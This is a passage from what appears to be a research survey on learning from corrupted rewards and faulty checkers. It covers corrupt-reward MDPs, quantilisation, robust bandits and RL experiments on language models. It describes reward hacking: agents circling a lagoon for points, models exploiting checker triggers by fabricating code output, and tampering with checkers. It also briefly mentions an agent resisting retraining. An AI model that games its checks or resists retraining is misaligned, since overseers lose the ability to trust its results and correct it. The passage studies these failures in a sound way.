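One could extend this to a discredited checker. A checker may return a pass because the program satisfied the tests or because someone altered the checker. Ordinary conditioning gives the second explanation a probability of 0.168. An agent that noticed the tests taking their usual time might give it only 0.05, and its credence that the work is good would then be about 0.802. If the agent later learned that someone had altered the checker, that credence would return to 0.5.

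However, the formula has the same form as Jeffrey's, with the $S_i$ as its cells. Active conditioning is rigid about what the learning event showed, though not about the claim the agent learned, so the independence proof applies again at that level. Yablo also accepts that there is nothing "definitively wrong" with the orthodox alternative of adding a description of the circumstances to the evidence. The objection is that this description would be too complex for anyone to see in advance what followed from it. That is plausible for human eyesight, but less so for a program that can log how long its tests took.

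### Feedback whose meaning can change

All these methods work best when the agent has anticipated how its source might fail. Demski's *Learning Normativity* describes a research programme for learners that depend less on such foresight. The programme starts from the observation that any feedback may be wrong, since teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain spelling errors and reward signals can be corrupt. Demski distinguishes uncertain feedback, which the learner treats with less than full confidence, from reinterpretable feedback, whose meaning the learner can revise.

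Suppose the coding agent discovers that for a month the checker recorded each fail as a 1 and each pass as a 0. Each 1 was a fail, so the right credence is 0.111. If the agent had treated every 1 as uncertain evidence of good work, it could discount the 1s, but that would only return its credence to 0.5. It can reach 0.111 only if it kept the 1s and can reinterpret them as fails.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a later post in which Demski defends the programme, gives systematic human bias as a reason for wanting this ability. If reviewers favour code with many comments, trusting each approval only 80% won't help much, because thousands of approvals will share the same bias.

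A designer could list several possible meanings of the feedback and let the agent learn which is right. But the method for choosing among them could also be wrong, as could any method for correcting that one. Demski therefore wants a system that learns at all these levels together and accepts feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers. In a comment on the later post, Demski says such a system apparently must violate Bayes' theorem. Each hypothesis would include claims about which hypotheses deserve trust. An observation would change the agent's credences through the likelihoods, then change them again as those claims became more or less credible. Demski admits it is unclear how this should work.

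In 2021, Jérémy reviewed the programme for a group that also included Adam Shimi and Joe Collman. Jérémy objected that learning what feedback means only restates the problem of specifying what people want, since feedback about meaning can also be wrong. If a system instead examines its own reasoning, the result depends heavily on its prior, and different systems are not guaranteed to reach the same conclusions. Jérémy also found no argument in the original post that these abilities are critical for safety, but noted that Demski supplied one later. The design Demski sketched in the original post turns each piece of feedback into a fixed update, so the system cannot reinterpret that feedback later.

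A more limited approach is to model the people who give the feedback. Evaluators may misunderstand what an AI system did in a complex task, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback more reliably. For example, if a reviewer approved a fix after reading a forged test report, a designer who knew this could treat the approval as meaning "good, if the report is genuine".

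### What a trained network would need

GRPO turns a pass into small changes to many of a neural network's parameters instead of storing the verdict separately, and the changed model then writes different answers for the checker to judge. Developers therefore can't remove a bad verdict as simply as they could divide out a recorded factor. If they stop using the faulty checker, they stop reinforcing bad habits but do not reverse them. Telling the model about the fault may change what it writes about the checker without weakening those habits.

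Retraining is the closest equivalent of Gallow's remedy. The developers can correct or drop the bad verdicts and train again from a copy of the model saved before the fault. To do this, they need the raw verdicts, the answers those verdicts refer to, and a record of which version of the checker produced each verdict. GRPO's standardised rewards can't adequately replace the raw verdicts, because they also depend on how the other answers in the group scored.

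In supervised learning, developers can reuse the same examples with corrected labels. Retraining is harder in reinforcement learning because the bad rewards influenced which answers the model wrote later, so developers also need to generate new answers. Designers who correct for error rates face the same task if they discover that their rates were wrong, since the rewards calculated from them were all wrong too. An agent that plans to preserve its current reward function, like the one on the grid that avoided its user, would also have a reason to resist retraining.

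### A test that could decide between the replies

In the simple case, four methods return the agent to 0.5: conditioning on the report, Miller's finer partition, Gallow's rule and the extension of Yablo's. An experiment to distinguish them would therefore need harder cases. Researchers could give several agents, each with a different update rule, the same verdicts from two checkers, and later reveal that one checker was faulty. They could then compare each agent's credences with those of an agent that had the correct information from the start. The faults should include one the designers had listed, one they had not, and one that swapped passes and fails.

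A finer partition would be good enough if a single catch-all hypothesis, such as "this checker is unreliable for some reason", brought the agent close to the right credences in every case. The catch-all would probably fail on the swapped verdicts, because it leads to a credence of 0.5 instead of 0.111. If every agent with access to the raw verdicts recovered, whatever its update rule, keeping good records would matter more than choosing between the rules. Demski's programme would have to do better than the other methods on faults that nobody had described in advance to justify its extra complexity.

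The researchers should also include false reports of a fault. Suppose an honest checker fails the agent's work, which lowers the agent's credence that the work is good to 0.111. If someone then forges a report that the checker had been failing everything, and the agent believes it, the agent's credence will return to 0.5. Whoever controls the evidence about a channel can therefore cancel the effect of its verdicts without altering the channel.

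## What can be learned when errors depend on where the learner goes

An agent whose only feedback is its own reward may never get evidence that its checker is faulty. Its actions also determine which rewards it sees. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Each lap gave it more evidence that circling earned points, but more laps could never have shown it that the designers wanted it to finish the race.

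### A decision process with corrupt rewards

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues model such cases by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1. It also has a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

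$$\tilde R(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

In an honest state, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower that short-circuits the household robot's sensor, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent always knows its state and the observed reward, but it never sees the true reward. For the coding agent, the states could be different ways of working, such as writing general solutions or copying the expected outputs into the program.

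The corruption function doesn't change over time, so a thousand visits to the shower are no more informative than one.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret. An agent's regret is the true reward it would have earned by following the best policy for its world from the start, minus the true reward it did earn. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest possible regret across all the worlds it might be in.

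### Every world has a twin

Suppose an agent observes a reward of 0.9 for one way of working and 0.2 for another. These readings may be accurate, or the true rewards may be 0.1 and 0.8, with a checker that reports every reward on a reversed scale. The agent would observe the same numbers in both cases, but its best choice in one would be its worst in the other.

Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general proof. For any world with true reward *R* and corruption function *C*, define a twin by

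$$R^-(s) = 1 - R(s) \qquad\qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The two reversals cancel, so the observed rewards are identical:

$$C^-_s(R^-(s)) = C_s(1-(1-R(s))) = C_s(R(s))$$

Any policy must therefore behave in the same way in both worlds. If it earns a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the first world, it earns *t* − *G* in the twin. Let *M* and *m* be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the first world. The most that a policy could earn in the twin is then *t* − *m*, and the two regrets are

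$$M - G \qquad \text{and} \qquad (t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$$

These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of that or more. *M* − *m* is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world. Choosing the world where this gap is largest shows that no policy can have a worst-case regret below half the maximum.

An agent with many options can do even worse than this bound suggests. If it can move freely among ten states, there is at least one where it spends no more than a tenth of its time. In some world that fits its observations, that state has a true reward of 1 and all the others have 0, so the agent loses at least 0.9 per step on average.

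The proof assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible, so the readings have no fixed connection to the truth. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, and treat it as a reason to specify exactly how the readings relate to the truth. A similar ambiguity can arise under much narrower assumptions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that copies an expert whose recorded actions contain an unknown amount of noise. If the record shows the best action 70% of the time and random actions otherwise, the expert may be perfect and the noise rate 30%, or the expert may choose the best action only 78% of the time and the noise rate may be 10%, and more recordings cannot show which is right.

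*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) makes the general point that when feedback is consistent with several reward functions, the worst-case error cannot fall below some minimum, even with infinite data of the same kind. The best remedy it offers is to add another kind of feedback that rules out some of those functions.

### Treating reward as evidence is not enough

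An agent might do well if corruption were rare and the agent knew it, so Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are certainly safe and that at most *q* of the *n* remaining states are corrupt. They rejected the alternative assumption that readings are never far from the truth, because a corrupt state like the lagoon can show a very high reward when the true reward is zero.

They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach and stay in any state, and it never gets trapped. Good states are also common. At least half of the *n* risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth have at least 0.9, and so on.

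They then compare a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected observed reward with one that maximizes expected *true* reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence. Both can have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, nearly the maximum.

To see why, suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and that at most two are corrupt. These three worlds all fit the observations:

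| True reward of the state that shows | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1.0 | 0.9 | as shown | 0.1 |
| World B | 0.1 | 0.9 | as shown | 1.0 |
| World C | 1.0 | 0.1 | as shown | 1.0 |

An agent that assigns corruption a low probability will settle in the state that shows 1.0. In World B it gets a reward of 0.1 per step when it could have got 1, so its regret is 0.9, or 1 − 1/10. An agent that assigns corruption a higher probability might avoid the highest reading and settle in the state that shows 0.9, but its regret would be just as large in World C. Staying in the safe states doesn't help, because in the proof they all give the minimum reward.

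The result assumes that the agent learns about a state only by visiting it, so nothing it sees elsewhere can contradict a false reading. It also requires that at least two states may be corrupt and that the agent's prior leads it to prefer one state to all others once it has explored. Nearly all priors meet the last condition, although a very even prior might leave several states tied.

A Bayesian could object that regret in the worst world is the wrong test. If World B has a probability of one in a million, it is sensible to ignore it, and the agent's choice is still the best one by its own prior. This objection is fair when corruption falls on states at random, but weaker when the agent searches for high readings, because the search leads it to states where readings are too high. In the boat race and the shower, the agent preferred the corrupt state.

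### Observing a state from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another state. For example, the household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. In the formal model, an agent in state *s* receives a reading for a randomly chosen state *s′*, and whether the reading is false depends on *s*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, *s* and *s′* are always the same.

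Take two states whose rewards can be only 0 or 1, and suppose the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. Its readings are 0 for the first state and 1 for the second:

| Feedback | Read in state 1 | Read in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 has 0 | State 2 has 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 has 0, state 2 has 1 | State 1 has 0, state 2 has 1 | (0, 1) |

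With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both readings false. With decoupled feedback, it receives the same pair of readings in both states. The agent then knows that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other rewards would mean that both states are corrupt.

The two readings might have disagreed, and then the agent couldn't have known which to believe. The general theorem therefore assumes that the agent can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states. Under that condition, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. A reading from a safe state is always correct. Otherwise the agent takes a majority vote, which works because at most *q* readings are false and the true ones all agree. If two states may be corrupt, readings from five states are enough because at least three are correct,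 while four readings might split evenly.

The expected time is finite but possibly enormous, because the agent in the proof explores at random. With four actions and a world that takes up to ten steps to cross, the bound is about 40 trillion times the cube of the number of states. A practical agent would need a better way to explore.

The theorem implies that, under the same conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that pursues true reward falls to zero over time. If its average regret didn't fall to zero in some world to which it gives a positive probability, the agent would expect to do better by exploring first and then exploiting what it found. But the agent already follows the policy that it expects to do best.

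Some ways of teaching an agent meet the conditions more easily than others. Stories can describe almost any state and can be told to the agent almost anywhere. Designers can give it careful human evaluations in a laboratory they have made safe. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward by watching a human act, is a borderline case. Some researchers argued that such an agent was immune to corruption because it treats what it sees only as evidence, but Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. The agent always misperceives the human's action in one state and gets no evidence from the other about which state the human prefers, so it settles in the wrong one. They suggest combining several sources, much as people learn their values from pleasure and pain, example, stories and their parents' judgements.

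### When observers share a mistake

The majority vote works because a corrupt observer affects only its own readings. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge 20% of programs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Now suppose all reviewers misjudge the same tenth of programs, and each independently misjudges 11% of the rest. Each reviewer is still wrong about 20% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 11% of the time, and adding reviewers cannot bring this below 10%.

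In the terms of the theorem, a program that fools everyone makes every observer corrupt, so *q* is at least the number of observers and there can't be more than 2*q* of them. If all the observers are wrong in a consistent way, the twin argument applies again, and the agent cannot distinguish this world from one in which they are all right. A later section covers how often AI judges make the same mistakes as each other.

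Collecting more opinions from the same sources doesn't solve the problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons from several experts, some of them adversarial. More comparisons improved the result on a walking task when most experts were reliable, but not when adversarial experts dominated. On a running task with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, a method that learned how far to trust each expert scored about 800, while the standard methods levelled off far below that.

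A safe observer removes the need for a majority. For the coding agent, this could be a clean machine that the agent cannot reach and that runs a separate set of tests. This makes tampering harder, but if the separate tests have the same gaps as the original ones, the machine is not a safe observer for programs that exploit those gaps.

### Choosing at random among the better options

Designers can't always provide such feedback. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent without it can still reduce its losses by optimizing less hard, an idea called quantilisation that they take from Jessica Taylor. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

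In the ten-state example, the threshold that gives the best guarantee is about 0.55, so the agent picks one of the five states with readings of 0.6 or more. Its average true reward is 0.8 in World A, 0.62 in World B and 0.64 in World C. The agent that always picks the state with the highest reading earns 1 in World A but only 0.1 in World B.

The general guarantee follows from counting. At most *q* of the states above the threshold are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ. Because good states are common, at least a share 1 − δ of all the states are above the threshold. If there are *N* states altogether, the average true reward is therefore at least

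$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

This is largest when $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/N}$, which gives an average regret of at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, whereas the regret of both Bayesian agents can be close to 1 under the same assumptions.

Randomness helps here, as it does against an opponent who can predict your moves, because no single state is certain to be the agent's choice, so a few badly placed corrupt states can't ruin its performance. But the agent must randomize over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while the quantilising agent chooses between the two states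 with equal probability. A language model that samples among highly rewarded programs may have the same weakness if most of those programs use one exploit.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. These were the average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs:

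| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The softmax version, which chooses better-looking actions more often, did only slightly better. The quantilising agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely because a run that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing.

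The experiment is a weaker test of the theorem than it seems. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, but most tiles are worth only 0.1, so good states are not common and the guarantee doesn't apply. With one goal tile, that threshold gave a true reward of 0.05. Choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile would have given about 0.45, so the agent must have ended up on the corrupt tile much more than half the time.

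Taylor's version draws options from a trusted distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction of them. An agent that uses the top 1% can make no option more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, as implied by the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If a person would tamper with the checker once in 10,000 attempts, the agent will do so at most once in 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

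Another objection is that the method can reduce performance. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent could give up that much observed reward and choose among many ways to win. In other tasks the best honest solutions may be rare, and an agent that picks at random from a wider group will often miss them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects a significant loss of performance and does not expect the method to be cost-effective.

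Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, find the corrupt states from rewards alone by assuming instead that similar states have similar true rewards, and that corrupt readings differ sharply from those around them. Their algorithm marks the states that conflict most with the others as corrupt, and stops when no conflicts remain. On two small grids, an agent using this algorithm earned a true reward of 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, but needed about twice as many episodes. An ordinary agent earned 48.

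In effect, neighbouring states provide the outside observations of a state that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. But the designer has to specify which states are similar, which would be difficult when the states are programs, because changing one character can make a correct program useless.

### Learning with a limited amount of corruption

A separate line of research limits the total amount of corruption instead of the number of corrupt states. It began with *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018). In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. In this paper's version, an adversary may also alter the rewards in each round. For example, a competitor's bots might distort the clicks a website uses to choose which advertisement to show. The corruption budget *C* is the sum,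 over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any option's reward in that round.

A few false readings at the start can make a standard algorithm discard the best option and never try it again. Lykouris and colleagues run several learners side by side, some fast and some slow. The slow ones receive only a small share of the rounds, and therefore of the corruption, and they can overrule the fast ones. Regret grows in proportion to the total corruption *C*, and Lykouris and colleagues prove that no algorithm that performs optimally without corruption can avoid this.

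*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) extended this to problems with many states. Over *T* episodes, its algorithm's regret, measured in uncorrupted reward, is at most about √*T* + *C*, leaving out constants and other factors. The algorithm does not need to know *C*, because it runs several learners that each assume a different value.

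An adversary can do more damage if it sees the learner's choice before tampering with the reward. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, studied options described by *d* features. Each unit of corruption adds about √*d* to the regret if the adversary has to act before seeing the choice, and about *d* if it can act afterward. A learner that never randomizes gains nothing when the adversary has to act first, because the adversary can predict its choice. Many algorithms give extra weight to rewards from options they rarely try. If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, its reward may be multiplied by 100, so an adversary that waits until the option is chosen can do 100 times the damage. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, found a way to prevent this even when the true rewards also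 change from round to round. Over *T* rounds with total corruption *C*, their method's regret is about *d*√*T* + *dC*, which matches the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

These guarantees do not contradict the theorems about corrupt states, because a fixed budget rules out the kind of corruption those theorems describe. Suppose *T* is 10,000 and an adversary has a budget of 50. If we ignore constants, the regret is at most about 150, or 0.015 per round. Now suppose the learner settles on an option that always shows 1 but is worth 0.1. Each choice adds 0.9 to the total corruption, which reaches 9,000. The bound is then 9,100, which is no help because the learner can't lose more than 10,000 anyway. A fixed budget is a suitable model of an outside attacker with limited resources, but not of a permanent fault that the learner has a reason to revisit.

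Human feedback can fit either description. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that receives one human comparison per episode, when an adversary may reverse at most *C* of them. The method gives less weight to unfamiliar kinds of comparison, where a false label would do the most damage, and its extra regret is again proportional to *C*. This is a good guarantee against a few malicious reviewers. But if reviewers consistently prefer longer answers, the number of wrong comparisons will keep growing as long as the learner produces long answers.

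Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, allow the corruption to continue forever. In their model, each reward is corrupt with a fixed probability ε below one half, and a corrupt reward can be any number. Their algorithm discards extreme readings before averaging the rest. As it collects more data, its error falls to about √ε, and they prove that no algorithm can remove an error of that order. The probability of corruption is the same in every state, so most readings from any state are uncorrupted, whereas every reading in the lagoon is false.

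### What the theorems mean for the five views

The theorem about a regret of 1 − 1/*n* most weakens the view that an agent should condition on its reports and model their source, because the agent that fails does both and also wants true reward. But the same agent succeeds when it has decoupled feedback. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on a model of the channel when there is no other way to check it, not against revising beliefs by conditioning.

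Fixed weights of evidence fail with ordinary feedback, as they do with any repeated signal, but do better with separate observers. If every observer's verdict has the same weight, for or against, adding up the weights gives the same answer as a majority vote. An agent that used Jeffrey's rule would have to combine the verdicts before applying the rule.

Correcting for error rates fails if the designers use one average rate for all states, just as it failed for questions with wrong answer keys. Everitt and colleagues point out that their results don't apply when the designers know exactly how the observed reward relates to the true reward, because they could then calculate the true reward. But to learn that relation for each state, the designers would need some other evidence of the state's true reward, which is decoupled feedback.

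The strongest view is that designers should remove the learner's influence over its feedback, but the learnability theorem supports it only while the corruption function stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent's actions can change that function or cause it to mistake which state it is in. A coding agent that permanently alters a program all its reviewers rely on could corrupt most of the honest observers, and would also defeat decoupled approval. Even accurate feedback about the true reward won't stop an agent that pursues only the observed reward.

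## Whether training tolerates errors the learner can trigger

In the worst cases that the theorems about corrupt states allow, a learner loses almost all the reward it could have earned. Language models trained with flawed checkers sometimes come close to that loss, but in many other experiments they end up nearly as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker. Which outcome occurs depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger the checker's mistakes.

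Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close variant, which compares the rewards for several answers to the same question. If the rewards are all the same, the model learns nothing from that question. Researchers then use a checker they trust to measure accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right on its first attempt.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues describe this training as a competition between good and bad answers. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers to a question that are bad, η the size of the training steps and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In the simplest version of their theory, *p* changes at the rate

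$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, bad answers should eventually die out, and noise should only delay this. If J is zero, the model should stay where it is on average, and if J is negative, bad answers should take over.

They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with about 10,000 Python problems. They ran the tests on each program and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

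| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

With the honest checker's error rates, shown in the second row, the model improved nearly three-quarters as much as it did with perfect verdicts. The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. The equation suggests that this happened because training divides by σ. When 87% of the answers to a question are bad, σ is about 0.44 for the checker that makes only false positives and 0.19 for the one that makes only false negatives, so training should start more than twice as fast with the second checker.

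No run lasted long enough to show whether a model trained on noisy rewards would eventually catch up. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, it would not catch up if developers penalize the model for drifting from its original behaviour, as many do. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller J leaves that point closer to the original model. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments for *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training.

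A model can still learn from very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. For a random 40% of the questions, they reversed the reward for every answer, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, which makes J zero, the model failed to learn.

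In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP's Python exercises and found that flipping the rewards of individual answers did more harm than flipping those of whole questions. Lv and colleagues had thought the opposite. Reversing the test results for 20% of the groups of answers to the same question lowered the score of 89.0 by less than one point, although the 95% interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, but only two runs had individual errors.

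The mathematics of GRPO makes the result plausible. Reversing every verdict in a group exactly reverses the update, so if this happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Individual errors can also create an update where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are right, the correct update is zero, and it stays zero if all eight verdicts are reversed. But if the checker rejects just one, that answer gets a standardised reward of about −2.6 and the others get about +0.4 each, so training strongly discourages a right answer. With a 10% error rate, at least one verdict is wrong in 57% of such groups.

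MATH-500 may be a poor test of what models can learn from noisy rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for phrases such as "First, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model kept going over its reasoning until it ran out of space. They conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning that the model learned earlier. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

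According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), methods that rely on noisy or random rewards do not transfer from Qwen2.5 to two other model families, Llama and OLMo. One possible reason is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some researchers instead attribute Qwen's gains to the clipping of policy updates, which might favour answers the model already tends to give. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping took effect at most 0.2% of the time in such a run, which is too little to explain the gains.

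Llama also seems to tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. The theory predicts only slower learning at that value, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will work, even when the errors are random.

Wrong answer keys seriously reduced even Qwen's accuracy. When every key was wrong, Zhu and Kang's model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained with correct keys. When they used random numbers as the keys, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. They object that random flips poorly represent real checkers, which usually follow fixed rules.

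### Fixed faults that the model did not learn to use

Zhang tested the effect of unchanging faults in a real checker, and chose the design and main criterion before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on the same 250 MBPP problems. One copy got its rewards from the weak original tests and the other from a much larger, stricter set. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and used the stricter tests to score both copies on 292 new problems.

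The copy with the weak tests collected 8.4 points more reward during training but was only 0.2 points less accurate on the new problems. Given the statistical uncertainty, the accuracy gap could be as large as 0.75 points, which is half of what Zhang had decided in advance to tolerate.

The model could exploit the weak tests. On the problems where these tests leaked, 46% of the programs that earned a reward were false positives, meaning they failed the stricter tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so the update favoured only false positives. Yet their share did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

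Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to make more. For nine of the 11 recurring errors Zhang examined, the same wrong outputs appeared at least as often in the untrained models' false positives as in the trained models'. The wrong programs also had little in common. All 55 confirmed cases of the largest recurring error were different programs, so no single trick was spreading.

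Because these faults do not change, designers can look for them before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the weak tests, measured the share that failed the strict ones. This share predicted fairly well on which problems training would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

The main results also held for small DeepSeek and Llama models, which makes this some of the best evidence that a leaky checker can be harmless. But all the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained fairly briefly, and a more capable model might work out what the wrong programs that pass have in common. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, the model trained with weak rewards did 1.6 points worse. This hints at damage, but five problems account for most of the gap, and it did not clearly recur in the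 other model families.

Gupta and Joshi also class Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys as errors that the model cannot exploit. This seems doubtful. The model already tended to give the wrong answers in those keys, and it earned more reward from them than from correct keys, although no single trick would earn a reward on every question.

### Errors that the model learned to trigger

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built triggers into a checker so that they could follow what the model learned. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with each version of the checker, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO, and tested the results on 500 new problems:

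| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
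| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited harm, and the models learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start of answers that were otherwise mostly sound. Soon nearly every answer passed, which left no difference in rewards to learn from. With "python", the models wrote Python-like code and then made up its output. One such answer gave −33.054 for the sum above, but the correct value is 79.637. Training reinforced this habit until the models could hardly do the task.

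A designer who measured J beforehand could easily have missed the danger. Suppose 10% of a model's answers use Python, all of them wrong, and 20% of its other answers are right. A checker that passes every Python answer and is otherwise perfect accepts 10 of every 82 wrong answers and rejects no right ones. J is about 0.88, so training should go almost as well as with a perfect checker. But Python answers always earn a reward of 1 and the others average 0.2, so training favours Python. If Python replaces everything else, the false-positive rate reaches 100% and the model gets nothing right. The theory behind J fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

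To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. Two things mattered most. One was how often the model used the phrase before training. The other was the phrase's "conditional advantage", which is the average standardised *true* reward of the answers that contain it. These four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase that always passes | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
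|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last phrase comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign, but it was rarer, and the model learned to answer correctly without it before the false reward could shape its behavior.

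A checker with fewer errors can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepts near misses so that it accepted only those above the right answer, or only those below it. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the model's accuracy fell more, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided errors taught the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

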